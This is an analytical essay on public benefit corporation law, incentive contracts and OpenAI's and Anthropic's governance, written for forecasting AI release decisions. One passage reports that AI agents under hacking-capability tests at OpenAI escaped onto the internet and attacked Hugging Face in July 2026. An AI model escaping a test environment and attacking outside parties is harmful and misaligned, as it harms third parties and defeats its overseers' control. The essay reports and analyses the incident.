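The safe harbor was enough to end the case. The plaintiffs accepted that the committee was disinterested, so they had to show that it was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved the deal.

Cook considered two standards for judging whether the committee was informed. The first was gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness. The plaintiffs admitted they had no evidence of that. The second was whether the committee had made reasonable efforts to inform itself. The complaint failed under this standard because the plaintiffs criticized only the search for a better deal, which concerned the stockholders' money, and did not claim that the committee had failed to inform itself about students or MPower's mission.

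The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected the argument because it was missing from their complaint and they had no facts to support it. They had not used their legal right to inspect the company's books and records before suing.

On the last condition, Cook applied Delaware's test for corporate waste, which is met only if a company receives essentially nothing in return for what it gives. MPower had received cash that it badly needed. Because the committee had breached no duty, the two investment firms could not have helped it breach one.

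This reasoning could also make it harder for shareholders who care about safety to sue. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests", and the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), took this to mean all three. Suppose a developer's board studied its sales forecasts and customer surveys but never read the testers' report. Under Gibson Dunn's interpretation, a complaint about the unread report alone might fail. A later court could well find that result absurd, since a board can hardly balance a risk it knows nothing about against other interests.

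Gibson Dunn warned against reading too much into the decision, which rested largely on what the plaintiffs had failed to claim. Cook did not decide which test of "informed" applies, or whether one director's conflict would remove section 365(c)'s protection from the others. He also did not consider whether the two firms controlled MPower and owed duties of their own. Gibson Dunn noted that a higher court might still review the decision. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) discussed the case that September and mentioned no appeal.

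### What a forecaster can learn from these rules

The rules help a good deal in predicting how a PBC's board will prepare a decision, but very little in predicting which option it will choose. After *Drakes Landing*, Gibson Dunn advised boards to keep records showing that they had considered all three interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another corporate law firm, gave similar advice. An outsider can therefore expect the board of a well-advised AI developer to read the test results, discuss investors, the public and the mission, and document these steps. The board would do the same before a release, a delay or a decision to withhold, so the steps don't help an outsider predict which it will choose.

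The earlier example with three objectives suggests that the duty does little to narrow a forecast. If investors, users and safety roughly stand for the three legal interests, a duty to balance presumably forbids a weight of zero on any of them. Points with a zero weight lie on the edges of the triangle of possible weights. Because edges have no area, excluding them does not change the forecast, and release remains the most likely choice.

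If a court adopted the stricter test of PBC enhanced scrutiny and treated any weight below 20% as unreasonable, directors could give safety a weight of at most 60%. Withholding would no longer be possible, because it needs a weight of more than 62.5% on safety. In the smaller triangle that remains, delay wins in 13/20 × 13/14, or about 60%, of cases and release in the other 40%. Judges do not use numerical weights, and Cook did not indicate where the range of reasonableness might end. Still, outsiders could learn more from a test of the balance itself than from a test of how directors prepared.

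The two kinds of company differ most in a sale. If a conventional board must choose between the $100 billion and $90 billion offers, a forecaster can be nearly certain that it will take the higher one, but to predict a PBC board's choice, she needs to know how much the directors value the safety testing. Sales of control are rare, but an urgent need for cash can lead to one, as MPower shows, and AI developers need a great deal of cash.

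The balancing duty may also not last. Until 2020, a PBC needed a supermajority of its stockholders' votes to become a conventional company. Delaware removed that requirement, as Gibson Dunn described, so a simple majority can now approve the change unless the company's charter requires more. A forecast that relies on the duty therefore also depends on who holds the votes.

### How much freedom conventional boards already have

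Directors of conventional corporations also have wide latitude, which makes the PBC look less unusual. Outside a sale of the company, Delaware courts usually apply the business judgment rule and presume that directors acted on good information, honestly and in the company's interest. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption by showing gross negligence, bad faith or a conflict of interest. If directors are on both sides of a deal, courts may apply the much stricter entire fairness test and examine whether both the price and the process were fair.

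The safe harbor in section 365(b) closely resembles this rule. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) called it a "statutory business judgment rule". A conventional developer's board could study the finished model's test results, delay the launch for three months and explain that an accident would damage the business. A court would almost certainly leave that decision alone, and it would probably also leave alone a decision to release the model. So for an ordinary launch, lawsuits constrain a conventional board about as little as they constrain a PBC's board.

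The objection is strong and, for most product decisions, probably right about the courts. But the two boards still have different duties. As Cook explained, conventional directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to increase stockholders' value. In the earlier example, where delaying a model would cost shareholders money but spare outsiders a greater loss, conventional directors who took that duty seriously would release the model. They could delay it by claiming a long-run business benefit they did not believe in, and a court would seldom find out. PBC directors could say openly that they were delaying it to spare outsiders the loss.

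How much this matters to a forecaster depends on whether directors follow duties that courts rarely enforce. Lawyers brief directors on those duties before important votes, and most directors probably try to comply. If they do, a forecaster can rely somewhat on a conventional board to pursue its single aim, even where no court would force it to. The balancing duty is less useful for prediction, because PBC directors could comply with it fully and still choose any of the three options.

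## How staff and managers respond when only some objectives are measured

The balancing duty applies to directors, but engineers, salespeople and managers do most of the work that makes a model profitable or safe. They are likely to pay more attention to what earns them a bonus or a promotion than to the company's charter. A developer can count its revenue to the dollar every month. It can also count the misuse attempts its safeguards stop, but that count is a poor guide to attacks nobody has tried yet. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the company rewards as well as what its directors intend.

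### Two tasks that compete for effort

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. One of their examples was a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. She may work harder at teaching basic skills but neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

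Suppose an engineer at an AI developer divides her effort between features that bring in revenue, *e*₁, and safeguards, *e*₂. On top of her salary, the company pays her *a*₁ for each unit of revenue effort and *a*₂ for each unit of safety effort, as best it can measure them. The burden of her effort, in tiredness and lost time, is ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + 0.5*e*₁*e*₂. Because of the last term, the more she works on features, the more burdensome an extra hour on safeguards becomes.

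She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as it pays:

*e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ = *a*₁

*e*₂ + 0.5*e*₁ = *a*₂

Solving the two equations gives *e*₁ = (*a*₁ − 0.5*a*₂)/0.75 and *e*₂ = (*a*₂ − 0.5*a*₁)/0.75. With rates of 1.0 for revenue and 0.6 for safety, she puts about 0.93 into features and 0.13 into safeguards. If the company raises the revenue rate to 1.2, she puts 1.2 into features and nothing into safeguards, even though the safety rate has not changed. She does no work on safeguards whenever the safety rate is half the revenue rate or less.

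Her safety effort is also harder to forecast than her revenue effort. Cutting the revenue rate from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers her revenue effort by 29% but doubles her safety effort. An outsider who is slightly wrong about the pay plan will still forecast her revenue effort fairly well, but could be badly wrong about her safety effort.

### Why a weaker reward for revenue can be the better contract

The company could pay more for safety. If it paid a rate of 1.0 for both tasks, the engineer would put 0.67 units of effort into each. But test results depend partly on luck, such as which weaknesses the testers happen to find, so a larger safety bonus makes her income less certain. If she dislikes risk, the company must pay her more to keep her. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this extra pay is ½*r*σ²*a*₂², where *r* measures her dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the safety measure,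 and *a*₂ is the bonus rate for safety.

Suppose the company can measure revenue effort perfectly and values a unit of either effort at 1, and *r*σ² is 2/3. With the engineer's effort costs, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best rate for safety at *a*₂ = 1/(1 + *r*σ²) = 0.6 and the best rate for revenue at *a*₁ = 1 − 0.5*r*σ²*a*₂ = 0.8. These are the rounded results if the safety rate stays at 0.6 and the revenue rate varies.

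| Revenue rate | Revenue effort | Safety effort | Value of the work | Cost of effort and risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The company has to compensate the engineer for her effort and risk, or she will leave. The highest revenue rate produces the most valuable work but the lowest net gain. At a rate of 1.0, the last bit of revenue effort costs her as much as it is worth, so the company loses almost nothing if she does slightly less. A little more safety effort, meanwhile, costs her only 0.6 per unit and is worth 1.

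In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If the safety measure became noisier and *r*σ² rose to 1, the best rates would fall to 0.75 for revenue and 0.5 for safety. So a company that measures safety badly should weaken both rewards, even though it measures revenue perfectly.

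Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a task that the employer cannot measure at all. A homeowner can tell whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail. In their model, any bonus for speed leads the builder to neglect detail entirely, and a job done without care is worth nothing. A fixed payment therefore works better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They assume that people do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. This assumption seems plausible for safety researchers who joined a developer because of its caution, but less so for its salespeople.

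These calculations include only the value of safety to the company. If the company also counted losses to outsiders and valued a unit of safety effort at 1.5, the best rates would be 0.7 for revenue and 0.9 for safety. The engineer would then put 0.33 into features and 0.73 into safeguards. A PBC that counts outsiders' losses should therefore pay its staff differently from a conventional competitor. If the two companies pay alike, a forecaster should expect their staff to work similarly, even if their charters differ.

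### Evidence from companies and schools

Holmström gave several examples of strong rewards that went wrong. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools.

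Holmström thought one likely cause of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico was that BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, while a short delay in repairing a backup system can seem almost harmless, so managers under pressure may accept the delay. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer might skip retesting the safeguards after a small change to the model in the week before launch.

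Scandals are a biased sample, since few people investigate companies where strong sales incentives did no harm. Research on how companies organize their sales is more systematic. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, whose work Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, studied electronics companies that could employ salespeople or use independent agents. The best predictor of employing salespeople was difficulty measuring each person's sales. Employed salespeople received fixed wages, while independent agents worked entirely on commission.

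Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the company. The evidence fits their model, but they knew of it when they wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test. The evidence also concerns sales and business upkeep, and a developer's safety work may be harder to measure than either.

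### Separate jobs, rules and promotions

A company can also reduce the conflict by giving the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it should assign the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong bonuses, and the remaining tasks to another, with weak bonuses. A developer could pay salespeople commission and safety researchers a fixed salary, so the researchers wouldn't lose a bonus by spending another month on a safeguard.

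Splitting revenue and safety into separate jobs does not help with the release decision, because whoever makes it has to consider both. If the chief executive makes the decision and most of her pay depends on growth, the safety team's fixed salaries may have little effect on it. A forecaster should look most closely at the pay of the people who can approve or stop a launch.

Rules can replace performance pay where performance is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours. For the same reason, a developer might forbid any release until its testing team has approved it, instead of rewarding each engineer for the right amount of caution. Outsiders could use such a rule in a forecast without knowing anyone's bonus. But the developer has to check that staff follow the rule,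 and Holmström noted in discussing BP that strict compliance with safety rules is hard to monitor.

Even employees on fixed salaries want promotions. Holmström argued that the desire to impress superiors can be so strong that a company needs no bonuses, but that desire also draws employees' attention to whatever is most visible. Superiors notice a successful launch more easily than an accident that a careful engineer prevented. He also mentioned work by the economists Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole in which employees respond to mission statements. If the mission lists several goals without ranking them, a junior manager may learn more from who was promoted last year, which outsiders rarely know.

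### Tying pay to safety results

A developer that wants to pay directly for safety must first choose what to measure. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional measure is worth using only if it adds information about what the employee did. In his insurance example, a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage the burglar does, so she should pay a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. Similarly, if a safeguards team affects whether criminals can misuse a model but not how much they steal with it, the team's pay should depend on the number of successful attacks, not the size of the losses.

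Test scores are available before launch, but staff can raise them either by making the model safer or by tuning it to the test. Suppose a unit of effort on either raises the score by one point, but only the safety work has value to the company, at 1 a unit. Suppose also that the cost of each kind of effort is half its square. If the company pays a bonus of *b* per point, an employee puts *b* units of effort into each. The company gains *b* from the safety work and bears total effort costs of *b*², so its net gain is *b* − *b*². This is highest at a bonus rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at a rate of 1, where the cost of the tuning cancels out the net benefit of the safety work.

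Another problem is that a bonus for reaching a target doesn't reward staff for exceeding it. A safety team that earns its bonus by stopping 97% of misuse attempts gains nothing more by stopping 99%. Holmström described how salespeople who have met the month's target delay further sales until the next month. The safety team could likewise save an improvement for the next model, where it might need the improvement more.

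Staff whose bonuses depend on a test score should not choose the test. An outside evaluator has less reason to make the score look good, though it may hope that the developer will hire it again. Forecasters can also learn more from a score that the developer's staff could not adjust.

Some harms appear only long after launch. Suppose careful work reduces the chance of a serious incident from 2% a year to 1%, and the company withholds $100,000 of an engineer's pay for three years and releases it only if no incident occurs. She has about a 97% chance of receiving the money if she was careful and a 94% chance if she was not, so careful work raises her expected pay by about $2,900. To offset a $50,000 bonus for launching on time, the company would have to withhold about $1.7 million.

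Near misses are more frequent than serious incidents, so they would provide more information about how careful people had been. But the company often depends on its own staff to report near misses, so a bonus for few near misses would reward them for not reporting. The company might do better to reward people for reporting problems, although some people would then report trivial ones.

Holmström favored making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares, and he thought waiting periods might still be too short. A longer wait would make an AI developer's managers care more about an accident that hurts the share price in three years, but it would give them no reason to care about harm to outsiders that never costs the company anything.

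### The manager with two masters

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that a manager who answers to two groups can excuse failing one by pointing to her duty to the other. An AI developer's chief executive who misses her revenue target can claim she was being careful with a new model. After an accident, she can claim the company needed the revenue to keep its lead in safety research. Jensen suggested in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that this lack of accountability helps explain why many managers like stakeholder theory.

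Under this argument, if neither investors nor the public can hold the chief executive to account, she can follow her own preferences, and an outsider has to know them to predict her choices. In the multitask model, she instead favors whichever goal her employer can measure and reward, which is usually revenue. The multitask forecast is more plausible where investors can replace her for poor results. A founder who controls most of the votes has more freedom to follow his own preferences, though he would have it at a conventional company too.

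Easterbrook and Fischel thought that society should change the prices a company faces rather than its structure. In a passage quoted by Kovvali (2023), they wrote that a company less likely to maximize wealth "will yield less of both good ends". If the law made the developer in the earlier example pay for the $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders, a board that cared only about shareholders would delay the release. Outsiders could predict the delay without knowing how the directors felt about the public.

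The proposal works only if courts or regulators can trace the harm and collect the money. A criminal may use several companies' models in one attack, and damages from a very large accident could exceed everything the developer owns. The case for changing the company's structure is stronger where the law cannot make the developer pay for the full harm.

Easterbrook and Fischel did not object to companies that openly choose an unusual purpose. In *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, Rock (2023) highlights their reply to questions about a corporation's proper goal, which was "Who Cares?" If founders set up a newspaper that puts publishing ahead of profit, the original investors agreed to that priority, and later investors bought shares at a price that reflected it. Easterbrook and Fischel were concerned about surprises, such as a company suddenly abandoning its promise to maximize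 profit.

Rock described the benefit corporation as a standard contract for companies that want to make enforceable commitments to people other than shareholders. Under such a contract, investors know from the start that directors may give up some profit, though they don't know how much.

### Why mixed goals may still produce commercial choices

Directors and managers who are free to serve several interests may still favor shareholders, because shareholders can usually replace them. Rock noted that large institutional investors and hedge funds now hold much of the stock in listed companies and watch its price, so most companies are under intense pressure to raise their share price. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests does not by itself give users or the public any votes, so a PBC with ordinary voting rights faces much the same pressure.

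The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how this pressure could work even when shareholders care about the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies their argument to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $100 and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $120. A shareholder would give up $50 a share to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But if there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares will decide the outcome, refusing the offer is worth half a cent a share to her, so she sells for the $20 gain. Enough shareholders may reason this way for the bid to succeed, even if most of them want it to fail. Directors who want to keep their seats may cut the testing themselves so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

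The argument fits a company with many small shareholders and ordinary voting rights. A bidder could not take over Meta or SpaceX this way, because their founders control most of the votes. But the Harvard chapter argues that weakening ordinary shareholders will not protect a developer's mission, because staff and suppliers can also hold large stakes in its future profits. The chapter calls those who do "superstakeholders". In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's staff, many of them paid partly in equity, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

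In the multitask model, an employee who holds shares gains from anything that raises the company's value, including safety work that prevents costly accidents. One engineer's work has little effect on the share price of a large developer, so her shares probably affect her daily effort less than a bonus would. Shares matter more when staff act together, because a threat by most of them to resign can change the company's value.

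If investors and staff with shares usually prevail, a developer with mixed goals may be quite easy to forecast. In the earlier scoring example, a board that gives safety very little weight always releases the model. An outsider could then forecast a PBC's decisions much as she would a conventional company's and be right most of the time. Her forecasts would be less reliable if people without shares chose the directors, or if the charter excluded profit from some decisions.

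## OpenAI's rule that puts the mission first on safety questions

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation bars its directors from considering shareholders' returns when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI accepted this rule in October 2025 so that two state attorneys general would consent to its restructuring. The rule preserves part of a broader one that had until then put the mission before profit on every question.

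### From a charity to a company with shareholders

OpenAI filed its first certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. It told the tax authorities that it would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The directors chose their own successors and could turn down any profitable project that did not serve the charitable purpose. Sam Altman, a founding director, said in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by a group of advocates who opposed the later restructuring.

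The directors soon found that donations would not pay for their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Under the terms described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), investors and staff could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive any profit above that. With a multiple of 20, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $200 million.

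The nonprofit's directors still controlled the company and put the mission ahead of profit on every question. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter found no legal duty that would have stopped the directors from harming investors, and the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 showed how much freedom the directors had.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to give up this arrangement. The business would have become a PBC without a profit cap, and the nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable programs in health, education and science. Even on safety, the PBC's directors would have had at most a duty to balance the mission against other interests. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

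The final restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the PBC's stock, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

| Structure | Who could give up profit | Rule for doing so |
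|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's directors | The charitable purpose decides every question |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors | The mission comes before profit on every question |
| Proposal of December 2024, abandoned | Directors of a PBC outside the nonprofit's control | Ordinary balancing on every question |
| PBC since October 2025, safety and security | The PBC's directors and the foundation's safety committee | Only the mission counts |
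| PBC since October 2025, everything else | The PBC's directors | Ordinary balancing |

### What the clause requires

Article III of the PBC's certificate defines the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the same article, which Fried and Reiter quote, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

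Those last words exclude more than profit. Directors would normally have to balance a customer's interest in getting the new model next month against other interests. On a safety question, they can consider that customer only as one of the people the mission is meant to benefit.

The certificate presents the rule as a balance the company has already struck. The drafters probably chose this wording because a rule that ignores two of the three interests might otherwise seem to conflict with the balancing duty in section 365(a). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which allows a certificate to change how a board uses its powers. The MPower case did not involve such a clause.

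Under the certificate, directors who follow the rule also breach no duty and have no liability for doing so. An investor who lost billions because the board delayed a dangerous model would therefore be very unlikely to win in court.

### One release under the structure

Suppose OpenAI has finished the model from the earlier example, which is very good at breaking into computer systems. For the rule to apply, someone first has to treat the model's release as a safety question, which should be easy in this case. The California agreement does not define "safety and security", but it specifies that the term includes everything the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides in that role. The committee can therefore bring a question under the rule by taking it up.

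OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must learn of a safety question before it can act on it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the foundation's board but not on the PBC's. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information its directors receive. But if engineers never send a worrying test result to the directors, these rights do not ensure that he will see it.

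The agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand stronger safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI publishes those thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, but an outsider who knows that a model meets them still cannot be certain that OpenAI will release it.

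Neither state's published terms mention a power for the committee to order a release that managers do not want, so a launch needs the consent of both managers and the committee. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that managers will propose an immediate release, and a 90% chance that the committee will approve it if they do, she should put the chance of that release at 72%.

The foundation's board has no separate vote on an ordinary launch. It can remove PBC directors, including any who defy the committee. The PBC also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Other shareholders can remove directors too, but they need two-thirds of the votes not held by the foundation and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter thought this power was weak because the foundation chooses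 the replacements.

Suppose the committee allows the release on the condition that OpenAI vets everyone who wants the strongest hacking features. The PBC's directors then return to ordinary balancing to set the price and plan the marketing. Staffing is harder to classify, because directors could treat the number of people who vet customers as a matter of safety or of cost. Lobbying appears to fall under ordinary balancing, which Not For Private Gain regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If so, directors could weigh lost sales when deciding whether to oppose a safety law, even though they could not when deciding whether to release the model.

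### How far the rule narrows a forecast

If the release counts as a safety question, the rule removes the investors' scores from the earlier example. Suppose directors think the mission includes the model's benefits to users as well as safety, and let *s* be the weight on safety. Release scores 8 − 7*s*, delay scores 7 and withholding scores 2 + 8*s*. Release scores highest if *s* is below 1/7, withholding if it is above 5/8, and delay in between.

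These are an outsider's forecasts if every value of *s* is equally likely. The first row is the earlier forecast for a board with unknown weights, and the last row is the forecast if there is a 70% chance that the company treats the release as a safety question.

| | Release | Delay | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary balancing | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| Only the mission counts | 14% | 48% | 38% |
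| 70% chance that only the mission counts | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Under the rule, delay replaces release as the most likely choice, but the outsider is about as unsure as before. The rule helps her more if she already has a rough idea of the directors' views. For example, if she knows that safety gets a quarter of the weight, she can be certain of a delay under the mission-only rule, whereas under ordinary balancing she could not tell whether the directors would release or delay. The mission-only rule gives her the same certainty for any safety weight between 1/7 and 5/8.

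Doubt about whether a question concerns safety reduces this gain in predictability, and engineers may in effect decide the matter before any director hears of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

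Outsiders do not know whether the committee heard about the problem before the attack. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The incident is weak evidence that directors put profit first, because they may never have heard of the danger, or may have considered only the mission and still misjudged it. It is better evidence that the rule offers little protection when staff do not raise a safety question with the directors.

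Critics of the structure disagree about the rule's reach. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety issues, which would often let directors override investors. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the foundation is overseeing the company too little. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by publishing its contract with the committee and the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority. It had published neither as of September 2026.

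### What the mission requires when delay has a cost

Under a rule that only the mission counts, considerations other than safety can still matter, because the mission is that AGI should benefit everyone. The certificate mentions safe development among the activities that the company "may" support.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of tax filings, and the last change removed every reference to safety. The tax forms do not control what directors must consider, because the California agreement ties the PBC's mission to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate. But without the safety wording, forecasters have one less public sign of how OpenAI's leaders understand the mission.

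A director who cares only about humanity could favor releasing a model immediately. Suppose a three-month delay would prevent 60 serious attacks by criminals but allow 30 that hospitals and banks could have stopped with the model's help. The delay would spare the public a net 30 attacks. But if a rival is about to launch a similar model with weak safeguards, criminals would switch to it at once, while the hospitals and banks could not because their defenses run on OpenAI's software. The delay might then prevent only 10 attacks and still allow 30, leaving the public with 20 more. The right choice under the same mission therefore depends on what the directors expect a competitor to do.

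The mission can also give directors a reason to consider money. OpenAI's lawyers have argued in court that advanced AI requires vast funding and that the company had to become more commercial to get it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). A director who accepts this could oppose a long delay because it might scare off the investors who fund the mission. Another director might think the mission could justify letting the company fail, as one argued during the dispute over Altman's dismissal. The clause does not settle which of them is right.

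The foundation's stake in the company makes the mission harder to separate from shareholders' interests. That 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and the foundation will receive more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the prospect of extra shares could bias the committee toward speed. Since the foundation plans to spend money on curing diseases, a director could describe a higher share price as good for humanity. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish that reasoning from concern for shareholders.

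The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation, makes an unusually specific promise about the company's mission. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. If outsiders could rely on this promise, they could predict a choice that almost no investor would want. Both attorneys general required the PBC to adopt the Charter as its principles. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding, and OpenAI has said little about how it would decide that the conditions had been met.

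### Who can enforce the rule

The safety committee is the first check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence against this view in May 2026. He testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

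The testimony shows that the committee uses its power, but the public record gives few details of when or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for a major sacrifice. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to help oversee the PBC.

Most of the foundation directors who could overrule the PBC's board also sit on it. In September 2026, nine of the ten did, all except Kolter. The California agreement requires at least one more director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named anyone. The nine must take annual training on the duties they owe in each role. A forecaster has to guess whether directors who have just discussed sales targets with the PBC's board can set those targets aside when they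 act for the foundation.

Outside the company, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have the strongest claim to enforce the rule. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She could go to court if the foundation's directors kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California's attorney general can take disputes over his agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent.

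California's terms also require the foundation to give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. Members of a foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available every quarter. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. That report could show how directors interpret the clause if it described real decisions.

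These powers work slowly compared with a product launch. Neither attorney general has to approve a release, and both would probably learn of a bad decision only after the model was on sale. They would then have to prove that directors considered money, which is hard if only the mission appears in the minutes. Both are elected, so how strictly the rule is enforced may also change when a successor takes office.

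Private enforcement looks even weaker. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and those who want more profit have little reason to complain that directors put profit before safety. Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, sued on different grounds in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

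On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim.

The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, interpret the mission-only clause, or rule on what the attorneys general may do. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal that IBTimes Australia reported in July was in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

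A stock market listing would bring in more investors who want returns. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change Article III, which contains the mission-only clause. The foundation keeps this veto and its power to appoint directors only while it holds its Class N shares, and the California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares.

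## Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's directors have the same balancing duty as OpenAI's, but without the rule that excludes profit from safety questions, so the duty doesn't settle whether they will release or delay a finished model. A forecaster who has read the charter therefore still needs to know who can elect and remove the directors, and what those people want. She should lean toward predicting a delay if people who favor caution choose most of the board, and toward predicting a release if those seats pass to people who want faster growth, even though the charter hasn't changed.

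A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven co-founders control most of the other votes. Outside investors have put in well over $100 billion but cannot outvote either the trust or the co-founders.

### The trust that Anthropic created in 2023

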